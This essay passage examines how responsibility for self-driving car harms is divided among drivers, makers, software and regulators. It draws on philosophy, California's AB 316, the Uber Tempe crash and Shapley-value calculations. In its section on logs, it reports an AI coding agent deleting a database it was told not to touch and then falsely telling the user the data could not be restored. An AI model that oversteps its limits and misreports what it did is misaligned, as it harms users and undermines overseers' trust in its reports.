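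*The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) cites several studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. This is compatible with the results of Awad and colleagues, who made a different comparison, between a human and a machine in the same car. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which participants held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans. None of these studies repeats the experiment by Beckers and colleagues with people who supervise self-driving cars every day. That would be the most useful replication, because those drivers know from experience how easily their attention drifts.

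### The moral crumple zone and the duty to watch

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes most of the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, protecting the system and the organisations behind it. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) applies the idea to automated driving, but also cites research in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought those humans had less control. So the crumple zone is a risk in some designs, but a human in the car doesn't always end up with the blame.

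In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, neither the car nor the driver reacted to a lorry across the car's path. Much of the press coverage focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which, according to Awad and colleagues, investigators later found no evidence. The rumour made it easy to blame the driver and drew attention away from why the car had missed the lorry and why its maker had relied on a human to notice.

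The obvious reply is that a supervisor who agreed to watch, and then didn't, is at fault, since the driver's only remaining job is to pay attention. Many participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues argued this way, writing that the driver had made a voluntary choice and a commitment, and should have known what it involved. This is a serious argument. The driver's inability to act in the last two seconds doesn't defeat it, because someone who reads the news at the wheel has given up that ability on purpose.

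The reply is weaker against a driver whose mind wandered, because that driver did not decide to stop watching and may not have noticed. They did agree to supervise, but people can only be expected to keep promises they are able to keep. Most drivers have never heard of the research on vigilance, but carmakers can be expected to know it. A company that asks customers for hours of unbroken attention, when it has good reason to think many can't provide it, shares the fault when they fail. It can reduce its share by monitoring drivers well, keeping speeds low enough for a slow human reaction, and warning buyers plainly that their attention will drift. If it does all this and a driver defeats the monitoring to watch a film, the reply applies fully again.

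Lambert's case is closer to the news reader's than to the daydreamer's, although he was showing his guests the car, not ignoring it. He knew the software, the display showed that he was speeding, and slowing down required no quick reflexes. Calling him a moral crumple zone would stretch the term, at least for the speeding. The term fits the first driver in the experiment by Beckers and colleagues much better. That driver was paying full attention when the car suddenly handed over control and crashed. Participants also blamed that driver more than the manufacturer. The reply about broken promises can't justify this blame, since the driver had promised to watch the road and was watching it.

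## Can the system itself bear any of the responsibility?

In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, participants gave a machine that drove into a pedestrian at least 57 points of blame out of 100. It isn't obvious what they were blaming. Someone who says that the car chose 78 km/h may mean that the software caused the speed, that it in some sense decided on the speed, or that it deserves blame and should answer for it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and it is much easier to show that the software caused the speed than that it deserves blame.

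The software clearly helped to cause the speed of 78 km/h, since Lambert wanted 65. But something can be a cause without being responsible, as when ice on the road causes a crash. Companies sometimes rely on this distinction. After the fatal crash in 2016, Tesla promised to make its sensors better at spotting moving objects in strong sunlight, but insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) reads this as partly admitting that the product helped to cause the death, while denying legal and perhaps moral responsibility.

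### Did the car decide on 78?

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) gives three conditions for a system to make choices of its own. It must pursue goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. List would test for these by asking whether the best explanation of the system's behaviour includes them. He doesn't require consciousness, and he thinks deterministic software can still make choices. The exact state of a self-driving car's circuits may allow only one next step, but a broader description, such as "it wants to keep moving and believes the road is clear", fits many different circuit states, and these can lead to different speeds.

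Suppose Lambert's car drove at 78 because it had misread the speed limit as 80. On List's account, this "belief" about the limit controlled the car's speed if the car would have driven slower without it and about as fast with it on similar roads. A complete list of the network's parameters would explain the speed less well, because the same misreading could occur with slightly different parameters.

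List doesn't want to credit every machine with choices. A fixed rule that assigns one move to each position explains a chess computer's play just as well as saying that it chooses the best move, and a thermostat is simpler still. By this standard, ordinary cruise control doesn't decide anything. The network behind Full Self-Driving is a better candidate, since nobody can explain its driving as a whole by working through billions of parameters. But the way it sets its speed might still resemble a thermostat. If a short formula containing the speed limit, the profile and the surrounding traffic predicted the speed well, saying that the car chose it would add little.

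The fact that no engineer specified 78 doesn't show that the system decided on it. A random number generator is unpredictable, but it chooses nothing. List always chooses a drink without alcohol, and it is still his choice even though his friends can predict it. As with the coin toss, Nyholm doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses the user.

Even if the car did decide, it might not be responsible. List thinks that many animals make choices but cannot bear moral responsibility, because they lack the capacity for moral thought.

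### Is the car a tool or a subordinate?

On the simplest view, the car is a tool, and only people answer for what it does. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue for this view by separating two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers use the word for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law. No current AI system has that capacity. A system's apparent decisions always come from objectives, constraints and permitted actions that people chose, and blaming "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from those choices.

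Air Canada argued in 2024 that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, after the chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the customer 812 Canadian dollars.

The tool view works well for deciding who should explain the 78 km/h, because it traces the speed back to the people who trained Standard, tested it and removed the speed offset, and to Lambert, who switched it on. It doesn't show that any of them knew enough to deserve blame.

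Nyholm accepts that automated cars are fairly sophisticated agents but denies that they act independently. In his account, the simplest agents pursue a goal in response to their surroundings, like a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. More advanced agents also follow rules, and may act under a supervisor who can stop them. Responsible agents can also understand criticism of what they do and either defend their conduct or change it. An automated car, like a small child, can do all of this except respond to criticism in this way.

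When a child rakes leaves at a parent's request and under the parent's supervision, the two are collaborating and the parent leads. Nyholm also gives the example of a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun and does most of the work, but an adult planned the robbery and supervises it, so the adult is responsible. Similarly, a self-driving car takes its destination from the traveller and its driving rules from designers and lawmakers, so responsibility lies with the people who start, supervise and manage the trip.

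Nyholm would identify the responsible people by asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferred driving style it follows, who can best observe its behaviour, and who understands broadly how it works. Ownership and people's roles matter too. For the speed of 78 km/h, supervision and the power to stop the car point to Lambert, while driving style and understanding point mostly to Tesla. Nyholm leaves open how much each answer should count.

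The argument hardly depends on the word "collaboration", which may be too strong because a car doesn't know that it is part of a joint project. The adult would be just as responsible for a robbery carried out with a remote-controlled toy. But the argument does depend on real supervision, which drivers often can't provide for long. Engineers also supervise a car when they study its records and update its software. They act too late to prevent a sudden crash, but in plenty of time to correct a driving profile that regularly makes the car speed.

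List objects that a system that waits for instructions can still make choices once it has started, much as a hibernating animal is a temporarily inactive agent. The two views are compatible, since software might choose how to carry out a trip while people remain responsible for starting it and for the limits they set.

### Could a car be responsible in the way a company is?

People already hold some non-human agents responsible. If a company spills oil, the law can hold the company to account even when the spill resulted from many small decisions and no single employee is fully responsible. In 2021 List argued that advanced AI could be similar. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, describes his proposal that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it works as a moral agent fit to be held responsible, or if somebody has agreed in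 advance to take on liability for what it does.

To be fit for responsibility, a system would have to make moral judgments about its options and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and have enough control to choose. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, reports that List thinks companies can meet the moral condition through compliance departments and ethics committees, and sees no reason in principle why machines could not meet it too.

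The nearest equivalent in a car might be a separate module that checks each proposed speed against the limit and the risk to pedestrians, and can veto it. That would be a useful safeguard, but it isn't clear that it would amount to moral judgment. A module that compares two numbers can't recognise that a rule has a bad result in an unusual case and argue for an exception, as staff in a compliance department can. List's proposal is strongest for a future system that could do this.

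The reply objects that a system can be very beneficial without being moral. Medical AI might make fewer mistakes than doctors long before anyone can build moral judgment into it, and banning it until then could lead to avoidable deaths. The reply also argues that it is unjust to make someone strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, just so that someone answers for the harm. A company has members, some of whom agreed to take on legal duties, but an AI system has no such members. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate injured patients without singling anyone out.

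This objection is weaker for cars than for some medical tools. The reply's example is a programmer who loses contact with an adaptive tool after it goes on sale. Tesla, by contrast, can still change Standard by remote update, sells the system for profit and knows more about it than anyone else. Tesla would be a reasonable choice to carry the liability, and it could accept that liability as a condition of sale without admitting moral fault.

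### What if nobody is fully responsible?

Nyholm summarises a well-known argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow about autonomous weapons, which builds on the same worry as Matthias's. The programmers can't fully predict or control what the weapon does, and the commander's orders don't fully determine it either. The weapon itself can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow's argument therefore leaves no one to hold responsible. The philosopher John Danaher adds that people will still want to punish someone, and he calls the result a retribution gap.

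The best case for such a responsibility gap on the road involves a car driving legally, say at 48 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. A rare reflection, which no reasonable test would have revealed, delays its braking by half a second, and the car kills a pedestrian before an attentive driver can react. The developers tested carefully and the driver watched the road, so it seems wrong to blame either of them fully, and pointless to blame the car.

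In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Daniel Tigard denies that even this leaves a gap. If responsibility leads back to a human, that human can answer for the harm. If it doesn't, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then nobody is a proper target of blame and the demand for one is mistaken. This is a good reply to those who insist on finding a culprit. It is less help to the pedestrian's family, who may also want an explanation, compensation and a change to the software. The people who chose to put the car on the road can owe the family these things without deserving blame, because they made that choice and benefited from it.

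Peter Königs accepts that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps but argues that the gaps need not be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this is close to a contradiction, because a gap that troubled no one would not be a responsibility gap. That reply seems hasty. Even if every gap is troubling by definition, the definition doesn't show how troubling a given gap is, or whether a car that kills far fewer people would be worth having despite the gap.

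The argument for a gap also assumes a stricter standard of responsibility than people apply to one another. *Find the Gap* points out that people routinely lack full knowledge and control of their own actions and still hold one another responsible, and it defends this practice partly because it helps to make people more responsible. Similarly, criticising developers for a failure they only partly foresaw may lead them to test more widely next time. Better data about cars may not settle the disagreement, since *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that it depends heavily on the older question of how much weight theories of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment.

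### Reasons, money and sanctions

A car can be literally accountable only if something in it responds to being held to account. One candidate is sensitivity to reasons. The officer who stopped Lambert could tell him that 78 was dangerous on that road, and Lambert could argue, apologise or slow down in future. The car could not respond to the criticism. A language model in the dashboard could produce a fluent apology, but it would mean little unless it came from the same judgment as the driving, so that a better argument would have changed the speed.

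Gogoshin thinks this standard is higher than the one people apply to each other, since nobody can observe another person's reasons directly. Blame hurts, so in practice people learn to avoid it by behaving well, whatever they are thinking. A robot that reliably followed society's moral rules could therefore count as morally responsible. Lambert's car would probably fail even this test, since other owners report the same speeding on the same road. Oddly, this approach could hold a car responsible for a rare lapse if it nearly always behaves well, but could not hold a car responsible if it speeds every day.

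Tigard is more flexible. According to Gogoshin, he adopts a theory in which responsibility has several forms, and a system might qualify for one without the others. If a car consistently speeds, that tendency could be attributed to it much as a character trait is attributed to a person. This can help people decide whether to ride in the car, but it doesn't give them anyone to question about the speeding.

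Assets are a more practical test, since a system that owned money could at least compensate people. Suppose a car paid 2 cents per kilometre into its own account and drove 12,500 km a year. At 250 euros a year, it would take 12,000 years to cover one death at the 3 million euros assumed earlier. A pool of 12,000 cars could cover one death a year, but that would be insurance paid for by the owners or the maker. The reply to List similarly argues that if the developer holds the money, the result is ordinary corporate responsibility.

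A fine would not bother a car, because a car doesn't want anything that money can buy. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, notes that courts fine companies too, although a company is unlikely to feel the right sort of remorse. But a fine on a company affects shareholders and managers, who can feel it and change what the company does, whereas a fine on a car affects no one unless its owner or maker pays it.

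### Is retraining a punishment or a repair?

Developers can retrain a system after it has done something wrong, for example with a heavier penalty for speeding, or they can withdraw it. Retraining looks rather like the conditioning that Gogoshin describes.

Punishment depends on a past offense, whereas repair depends on the risk of a future fault. A driver owes a fine for speeding even if he will never speed again, and owes nothing for speeding he hasn't yet done. By this test, retraining is a repair. If test drives had shown that Standard would reach 78 on that road, Tesla should have corrected it before any customer's car did so, and if a fault could not recur, there would be no reason to retrain. An update also changes every car that receives it, including cars that never broke the limit, which would be unjust as a punishment but is desirable in a repair.

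Scrapping Lambert's car would not punish the right thing either. On List's account, the agent would be the running system, not the hardware, and the same software would keep driving other cars. Withdrawing the software from every car would hurt the company, which would lose sales, and the owners, who would lose a feature they paid for, rather than the system. A regulator may well intend the lost sales as a penalty on the company.

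Tigard suggests that people can respond to a machine's failures by looking ahead. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a paper on developers' responsibility for neural networks, objects that debugging is the right response to a malfunction but by itself does little to keep developers from releasing unsafe products. If a company could blame every failure on the software and fix it afterwards at little cost, it would have less reason to find failures before release.

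None of this rules out a future system that understands criticism, has lasting goals of its own and changes its conduct because of what it stands to lose. It might be possible to punish such a system in the literal sense. But the systems that best meet the conditions for responsibility could also be the hardest to hold responsible, since Tigard notes that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that surpasses humans in general intelligence.

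### Logs, explanations and refusals

A system that can't answer for a decision can still record information that helps people do so. If the car logged the driving profile, detected speed limit, target speed, software version and pedal positions, investigators could confirm Lambert's statement that he was in Standard and narrow down the cause. A detected limit of 80 would suggest a problem with the sign recognition or the map, while a correct limit of 50 with faster traffic around the car would suggest a problem with how Tesla lets Standard follow other cars. With the recorded sensor data, engineers could rerun the same seconds with a different limit or profile and see whether the speed changed.

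Medsker and Virmani want systems to log their actions as they happen, in records that nobody can alter later, because a system that causes harm can also produce a false explanation for it afterwards. In 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit wiped a database that its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to touch. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand. A car's plain-language explanation of its speed could be just as wrong, so it is only a lead to check against the log.

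Explanations are still worth having. List cites research finding that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. "The profile allows it" explains why the car exceeded 50, but not why it did 78 instead of 65. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* treats the demand for answers as a way of locating responsibility, and asking why the car did 78 instead of 65 would help find the person at Tesla who can answer.

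A system can also help by refusing to act until a person decides. Suppose the software had refused to exceed 60 km/h in a 50 zone until the driver confirmed a higher speed. If Lambert had confirmed 78, he could hardly have said that the car chose it, and the log would have recorded his choice. If he had been too busy with his guests to confirm, the car would have stayed at 60.

A company could abuse such a prompt. Medsker and Virmani warn that required human approval often serves as a shield against liability, because it seldom gives the person what a real override needs. Drivers who see the same question every few minutes will soon press "yes" without reading it. So the prompt should be rare, and the car should stay at the lower speed if the driver ignores it.

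### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316 prevents defendants in civil cases from shifting responsibility onto an AI by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, but the law is not limited to chatbots. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Krell's office, announced the signing, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

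The rule is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it can cover a carmaker and a driver in the same case. These defendants may not assert that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Software that sets a car's speed from camera images seems to fit this definition easily.

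Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, any other affirmative defence, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), contained the ban without this list. The phrase "person or entity" presumably doesn't include the AI, since including it would allow the defence that the ban rules out.

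If a Tesla in Standard hit a pedestrian in California at 78 km/h in a zone with a limit of about 50, and the pedestrian sued both Tesla and the driver, neither could escape liability by saying that the car chose the speed itself. Tesla could argue that the driver should have braked, and the driver could argue that Tesla removed the option to set a maximum speed. Either could try to show that the car would have hit the pedestrian even at 50, but would still have to account for the much harder impact at 78.

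Something like the banned argument could return in a dispute over foreseeability. Tesla could not say that the network acted autonomously, but it could offer evidence that no careful company would have expected 78 on such a road. Earlier complaints from owners would make that difficult, though the evidence might be convincing in a case like the rare reflection. AB 316 removes an excuse but doesn't create a new duty to pay. In its analysis of the bill, the California Legislature (2025) summarises the existing rule as responsibility for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Under that rule, a plaintiff may still recover nothing if all the defendants took such care.

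## How can responsibility be divided among the layers?

AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the software, but it doesn't set each defendant's share of responsibility for the harm. Dividing responsibility for the 78 km/h speed between Lambert and Tesla requires establishing what each one's job was and how much each one's choices affected the speed. Blame is a further question, and a precise percentage can make it look settled when it isn't.

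### Who had which job?

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, describe every responsibility in the form "Actor is responsible for Occurrence". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI-based system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. For each one, they also specify whether the responsibility is a task that goes with a role, a causal contribution, legal liability or moral responsibility.

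In this model, an AI system can have tasks and cause outcomes, but it can't be liable or morally responsible. "The software is responsible for warning the driver" can therefore describe a task, but if the warning comes late, the analyst has to look for the people who built, tested or relied on the software. This resembles the tracing test, except that it doesn't require one person to both understand the system and accept responsibility for it.

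Analysts look for problems by drawing a diagram of the actors, their tasks and the outputs that pass between them. They then check each task against a list of guidewords, much as safety engineers do for industrial processes, where "too much" might refer to a chemical. A task may be missing, late, insufficient, incorrect, duplicated or assigned to the wrong actor. An actor may also have too many tasks. Analysts can do this after an accident or before release.

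A review of this kind would probably have caught the problem behind Lambert's ticket. The software used to keep the car below the driver's chosen maximum speed. Tesla dropped that task in version 14, so a driver who wants a maximum now has to enforce it while also watching the road. The guidewords for a missing task and an overloaded actor both apply.

Ryan and colleagues tried the forward-looking version on their own software, which predicts complications of type 2 diabetes for use during a consultation. For several possible errors, they proposed that the clinician talk the case through with the patient or give priority to clinical expertise. Each remedy was sensible, but together they could lengthen consultations and leave the clinician with more risk than before the software existed. Designers of driver assistance could just as easily list "the driver will notice" as the remedy for every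 fault.

### The Uber crash in Tempe, role by role

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is an example of dividing responsibility after the fact. As she pushed her bicycle across the road, Uber's self-driving software repeatedly changed how it classified her. Each time, it lost the information about her path, so it couldn't predict where she was going and its warning came too late. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was distracted.

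Ryan and colleagues reviewed the findings of the official accident report, asking who had the relevant role, whether the failure contributed to the crash, and what the legal result was. The table lists the seven failures they judged to have contributed.

| Finding | Who had the role | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver not paying attention | Safety driver | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of the driver's attention | Uber | Not tested |
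| Limited risk analysis | Uber | Not tested |
| Automatic braking switched off | Uber | Not tested |
| Poor safety culture | Uber | Not tested |
| Crossing the road illegally | Pedestrian | None |
| Little state or federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | None |

Four of the seven failures were Uber's, but only the driver was convicted. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity, because a trial could have tested important questions about civil liability for such systems.

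The count of four to one doesn't measure importance, since someone could merge poor safety culture with limited risk analysis, or split either of them in two. The diagram also shows how the failures affected one another. Weak risk analysis contributed to poor software, which produced a late warning and left the driver less time to react. Uber also underestimated how much people relax when they supervise automation, and did too little to check on her. Ryan and colleagues argue that these failures shifted risk onto the driver. She was still at fault for not watching, but other people's failures made her job harder.

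One of their judgments seems too generous to Uber. They hold the company morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for the poor risk analysis, because staff were under pressure to deliver and the company discouraged them from raising concerns. The poor analysis may therefore not have been voluntary. That could excuse an engineer who feared for her job, but it hardly excuses the company that discouraged her. The diagram can't show this difference because it treats Uber as a single actor, and public records don't name the individuals involved. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs criteria for deciding who is morally accountable.

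### Does the design leave someone answerable?

A role diagram shows who was supposed to do what, but not whether a person could have changed the result. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) uses structural causal models to test whether they could. These models consist of variables, such as whether the driver brakes, and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others.

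To run the check, a designer picks an event, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and lists the people and companies that might have to answer for it. The designer then chooses a definition of accountability and looks in the model for the chain of causes it requires. If the chain is missing, the design has to change. Software and sensors can be causes in the model, but they can't be on the list, because only a person or an organisation with legal standing can give an account.

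Kacianka and Pretschner apply the check to a simplified version of the Uber car, in which every variable is either true or false. The car avoids the pedestrian if at least one of three things changes its path:

avoid = software OR emergency brake OR driver

In the crash, the driver, Uber's software and Volvo's emergency brake all failed to intervene. If the driver had intervened, the car would have avoided the pedestrian, so the driver's inaction was a cause. The same is true of the software, which makes Uber a cause too. Volvo built the vehicle and was responsible for its emergency brake, but it does not count as a cause because Uber had switched the brake off.

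If the car had no controls for the driver, nothing she did could change the result, so she couldn't be accountable for it and only Uber would be. Kacianka and Pretschner also consider a design in between, where the driver's input passes through the software. Who is accountable then depends on whether the software can overrule her.

It is easiest to hold someone accountable when the design has no human control. But Kacianka and Pretschner point out that companies may prefer to keep a human in the loop, because the manufacturer is then not clearly accountable for the system's wrong decisions. Companies could therefore have a reason to build the moral crumple zone discussed earlier.

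Kacianka and Pretschner treat having two candidates for responsibility as a design defect, which is stricter than necessary. Some organisations prevent confusion by requiring exactly one person to answer for each decision, but two parties can both owe an explanation. In Lambert's car, he could brake and Tesla had set the profile, so the causal model would identify both. That is a problem only if each can answer every question by blaming the other.

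All three models of the Uber car also lack anyone for the company or driver to answer to. Kacianka and Pretschner would give this role to the authorities, who would need enough evidence to understand what happened. After a crash, it is enough that the authorities can demand an explanation, but the two researchers suggest that regular reports would work better for speeding. That seems right, because most speeding harms nobody, so nothing prompts anyone to ask for an explanation. Lambert had to answer to a police officer, but no one at the roadside could question Tesla. The monthly reports that the Dutch regulator demands from Tesla come closer to providing the missing accountability, though the public sees little of them.

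A causal model can also correct the test lawyers often use, under which a person's conduct caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In an example from Kacianka and Pretschner, Alice is texting at the wheel, Bob runs a red light, and they crash. If Bob would have caused the crash anyway, the test implies that Alice's texting was not a cause, which most people would reject. The same problem arises within one car if the profile would take it to 78 km/h and the driver is also pressing the accelerator enough to hold 78. If either input were removed, the car would still do 78, so under the test neither is a cause. Kacianka and Pretschner use a more elaborate definition of causation, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed to match ordinary judgments about such cases.

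### How much does one car narrow another person's options?

These methods treat causation as a matter of yes or no. The Delft group behind the simulator study of silent failures has also proposed a way to measure it by degree. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, start from the idea that a road user who takes away another's safe moves is partly responsible for what happens to them. They count the moves that the other person could make without a collision, and compare two situations:

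influence = (safe moves if the car had behaved as expected − safe moves left by what it did) / (safe moves if the car had behaved as expected)

A score of 0 means the car made no difference, and 1 means it left the other person no safe move. The score is negative if the car gave the other person more room than expected.

Suppose a pedestrian needs 2.5 seconds to cross the lane and a car is 60 m away. She can set off now, after half a second, after one second or after one and a half, or she can wait until the car has passed. At 50 km/h the car reaches her after 4.3 seconds, so all five options are safe even if it doesn't brake. At 78 km/h it arrives after 2.8 seconds, and only going now or waiting is safe. The car has removed three of her five options, so its score is 0.6, even if she waits and nobody is hurt.

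The result depends heavily on what people expect of the car. If the expected speed is 65, the speed of traffic that Lambert wanted to match, the pedestrian starts with three safe options and driving at 78 removes only one, for a score of 0.33. George and colleagues show the same effect with two cars in a single lane. Moving one space towards the car in front scores 0.17 if the norm is to stand still, but −0.25 if the norm is to advance two spaces, so the same move changes from assertive to courteous. The formula can't determine which norm is right. A regulator would probably choose the speed limit, which would also prevent drivers from lowering one another's scores by speeding together.

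Other people's behaviour also affects the score. In one example, a car closes in fast on another at a junction and scores 0.7. If a third car waits instead of crossing, the score falls to 0.4, although the first car has done exactly the same thing. That is reasonable for a measure of influence, but it would be an odd way to measure how badly someone drove.

The measure can also miss people who block the same moves together. Suppose a second car drives beside Lambert's at 78 km/h and takes away the same three options from the pedestrian. If either car had slowed to 50, the other would still have blocked her, so each scores zero. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, solve this by scoring groups as well. Together, the two cars score 0.6. They tested the approach in simulations with eight agents each. The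 group effects were strongest when all eight crossed a junction aggressively, and faded as the agents got further apart. The individual measure is therefore least reliable in crowded traffic, where drivers are likely to argue most about who was to blame.

This analysis treats the car as one agent, so the pedestrian loses the same three options whether Lambert asked for 78 or the software chose it. The 2023 measure also leaves out history and beliefs, and counts all moves as equally likely. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) presents a later version that works with continuous movement instead of a grid, but still can't divide responsibility among the people behind one car. The paper proposes using it both to analyse past events and to guide a car's decisions.

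### Dividing the extra 28 km/h

The Shapley value, a method from game theory named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, can divide responsibility among the layers, at least for causation. The method introduces the contributions to a joint result one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average amount it adds.

Lambert's car went 28 km/h over the limit. Suppose this required three choices: Tesla made a profile that permits such a speed, Lambert selected it, and Lambert didn't correct the car. If any one of these choices had been different, the car would have kept to the 50 km/h limit. So if the choices are added one at a time, the first two add nothing and the last adds the whole 28 km/h. Each choice comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the excess speed, or about 9 km/h.

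This assumes that an attentive driver would always have corrected the speed. If such a driver would correct it only 40% of the time, the profile and its selection are enough to produce the excess in the other 60% of cases. The table shows the share of the excess that each choice adds in each order.

| Order of joining | Profile adds | Selection adds | Failure to correct adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, selection, failure to correct | 0% | 60% | 40% |
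| Profile, failure to correct, selection | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Selection, profile, failure to correct | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Selection, failure to correct, profile | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Failure to correct, profile, selection | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Failure to correct, selection, profile | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 43% | 43% | 13% |

The share for the failure to correct falls from a third to 13%, and the other two shares each rise to 43% (the total is 99% because of rounding). This fits the principle that people shouldn't answer for more than they could have controlled. Which version suits Lambert depends on how long the car held its speed.

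A serious weakness of the method is that the shares depend on how finely someone divides the choices. Suppose two teams at Tesla shaped the profile. One trained the network, the other decided not to cap its speed, and the excess needed both decisions. There are now four necessary choices, so in the simple version each gets a quarter. Tesla's combined share rises from a third to a half, although the car, the road and the speed are the same. In the 40% version, Tesla's share rises from 43% to 60%.

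Lambert's share also depends on what the calculation counts. He made two of the three original choices, which gives him two thirds of the excess in the simple version. If the calculation counts people instead of choices, he and Tesla get half each. A company could try to lower its share by describing the work of many departments as a single decision, and a lawyer for the other side could try to raise it by counting every meeting as a separate decision.

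One fix is to divide the excess among the three layers first, then divide each layer's share among the people in it. In the simple version, Tesla would keep its third however many teams it had. The result is more stable, but only because someone has decided in advance that there are three layers and that they count equally. The layers are a way of finding decisions, and they don't necessarily deserve equal weight.

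The shares also depend on what Tesla's profile is compared with. So far, the alternative has been a profile that stays at 50 km/h. If the alternative is a Standard profile that stops at 65, the speed Lambert wanted, it would have removed only 13 of the 28 km/h. In the simple version of the calculation, Tesla's share then falls from 33% to 15%, and Lambert's two choices get 42% each. Anyone who presents such percentages should therefore state what they think each party should have done, because that assumption can change the result more than the arithmetic does.

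The number of combinations to evaluate also doubles with each added choice, from 8 for three choices to 1,024 for ten. George, Guenov and colleagues suggest first identifying the agents who had some influence on the outcome, then perhaps using Shapley values to distribute penalties among them. For a car, the harder part would be finding out what would have happened in each combination. Engineers could rerun the software with a different profile, but the 40% for an attentive driver would have to come from experiments with people.

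### Why causal shares are not shares of blame

The 2026 group paper explicitly measures only causal responsibility. Moral responsibility also depends on intention, knowledge and wrongdoing, which none of the calculations above includes. In the simple Shapley example, the failure to correct gets a third of the causal responsibility whether the driver was filming the dashboard or had just had a stroke. In Tempe, Herzberg contributed causally to her death by crossing where she did, but we can't judge her blame with a calculation that treats stepping into a road and switching off a car's emergency brake as the same kind of input.

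The 13% share is low because an attentive driver would often have failed as well. It doesn't measure how reckless the driver was. Someone who watches a film at the wheel doesn't know in advance whether an attentive driver could correct the next fault. They take the same risk with other people's lives either way, so they are no less reckless when watching the road wouldn't have helped.

*Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) challenges the idea of dividing blame at all. It argues that how responsible someone is depends on facts about that person, the outcome and the relationship between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. According to the paper, people often mistakenly assume that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for each outcome, so that a larger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else.

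Suppose three people push a parked car down a hill into a crowd, and all three are needed to move it. The Shapley method gives each of them a third of the responsibility. If the car is heavier and ten people are needed, each gets a tenth. Yet recruiting more helpers doesn't make anyone less guilty of an attack, and it seems natural to say that all ten are fully responsible.

Other people's conduct can affect a person's responsibility by changing how much control that person has. Lambert seems less responsible for the car's speed of 78 km/h because Tesla had removed the speed offset, which left him with less control. His control is a fact about him, and it was the same whether Tesla removed the offset carelessly or after an honest and thorough safety review. His responsibility was therefore the same too, although Tesla's would be very different in the two cases. Blame can't be a fixed total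 divided between them, because Lambert's share would then have to grow whenever Tesla turned out to have a better excuse.

In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, people didn't strictly treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. They rated a human supervisor and a supervised car on separate scales that each ran to 100, and the two ratings added up to about 130. But they blamed the car less than when it drove unsupervised, perhaps partly because they thought the human had already taken some of the blame.

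Compensation is different because the payments have to add up to a fixed total. If a court awards a family 3 million euros, somebody has to divide that sum among the defendants. A Shapley calculation might be a reasonable starting point, provided that everyone can see its assumptions. Fines have no fixed total to divide, so a regulator could fine Tesla for selling a profile that speeds without reducing Lambert's ticket.

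### Should responsibility follow the speed?

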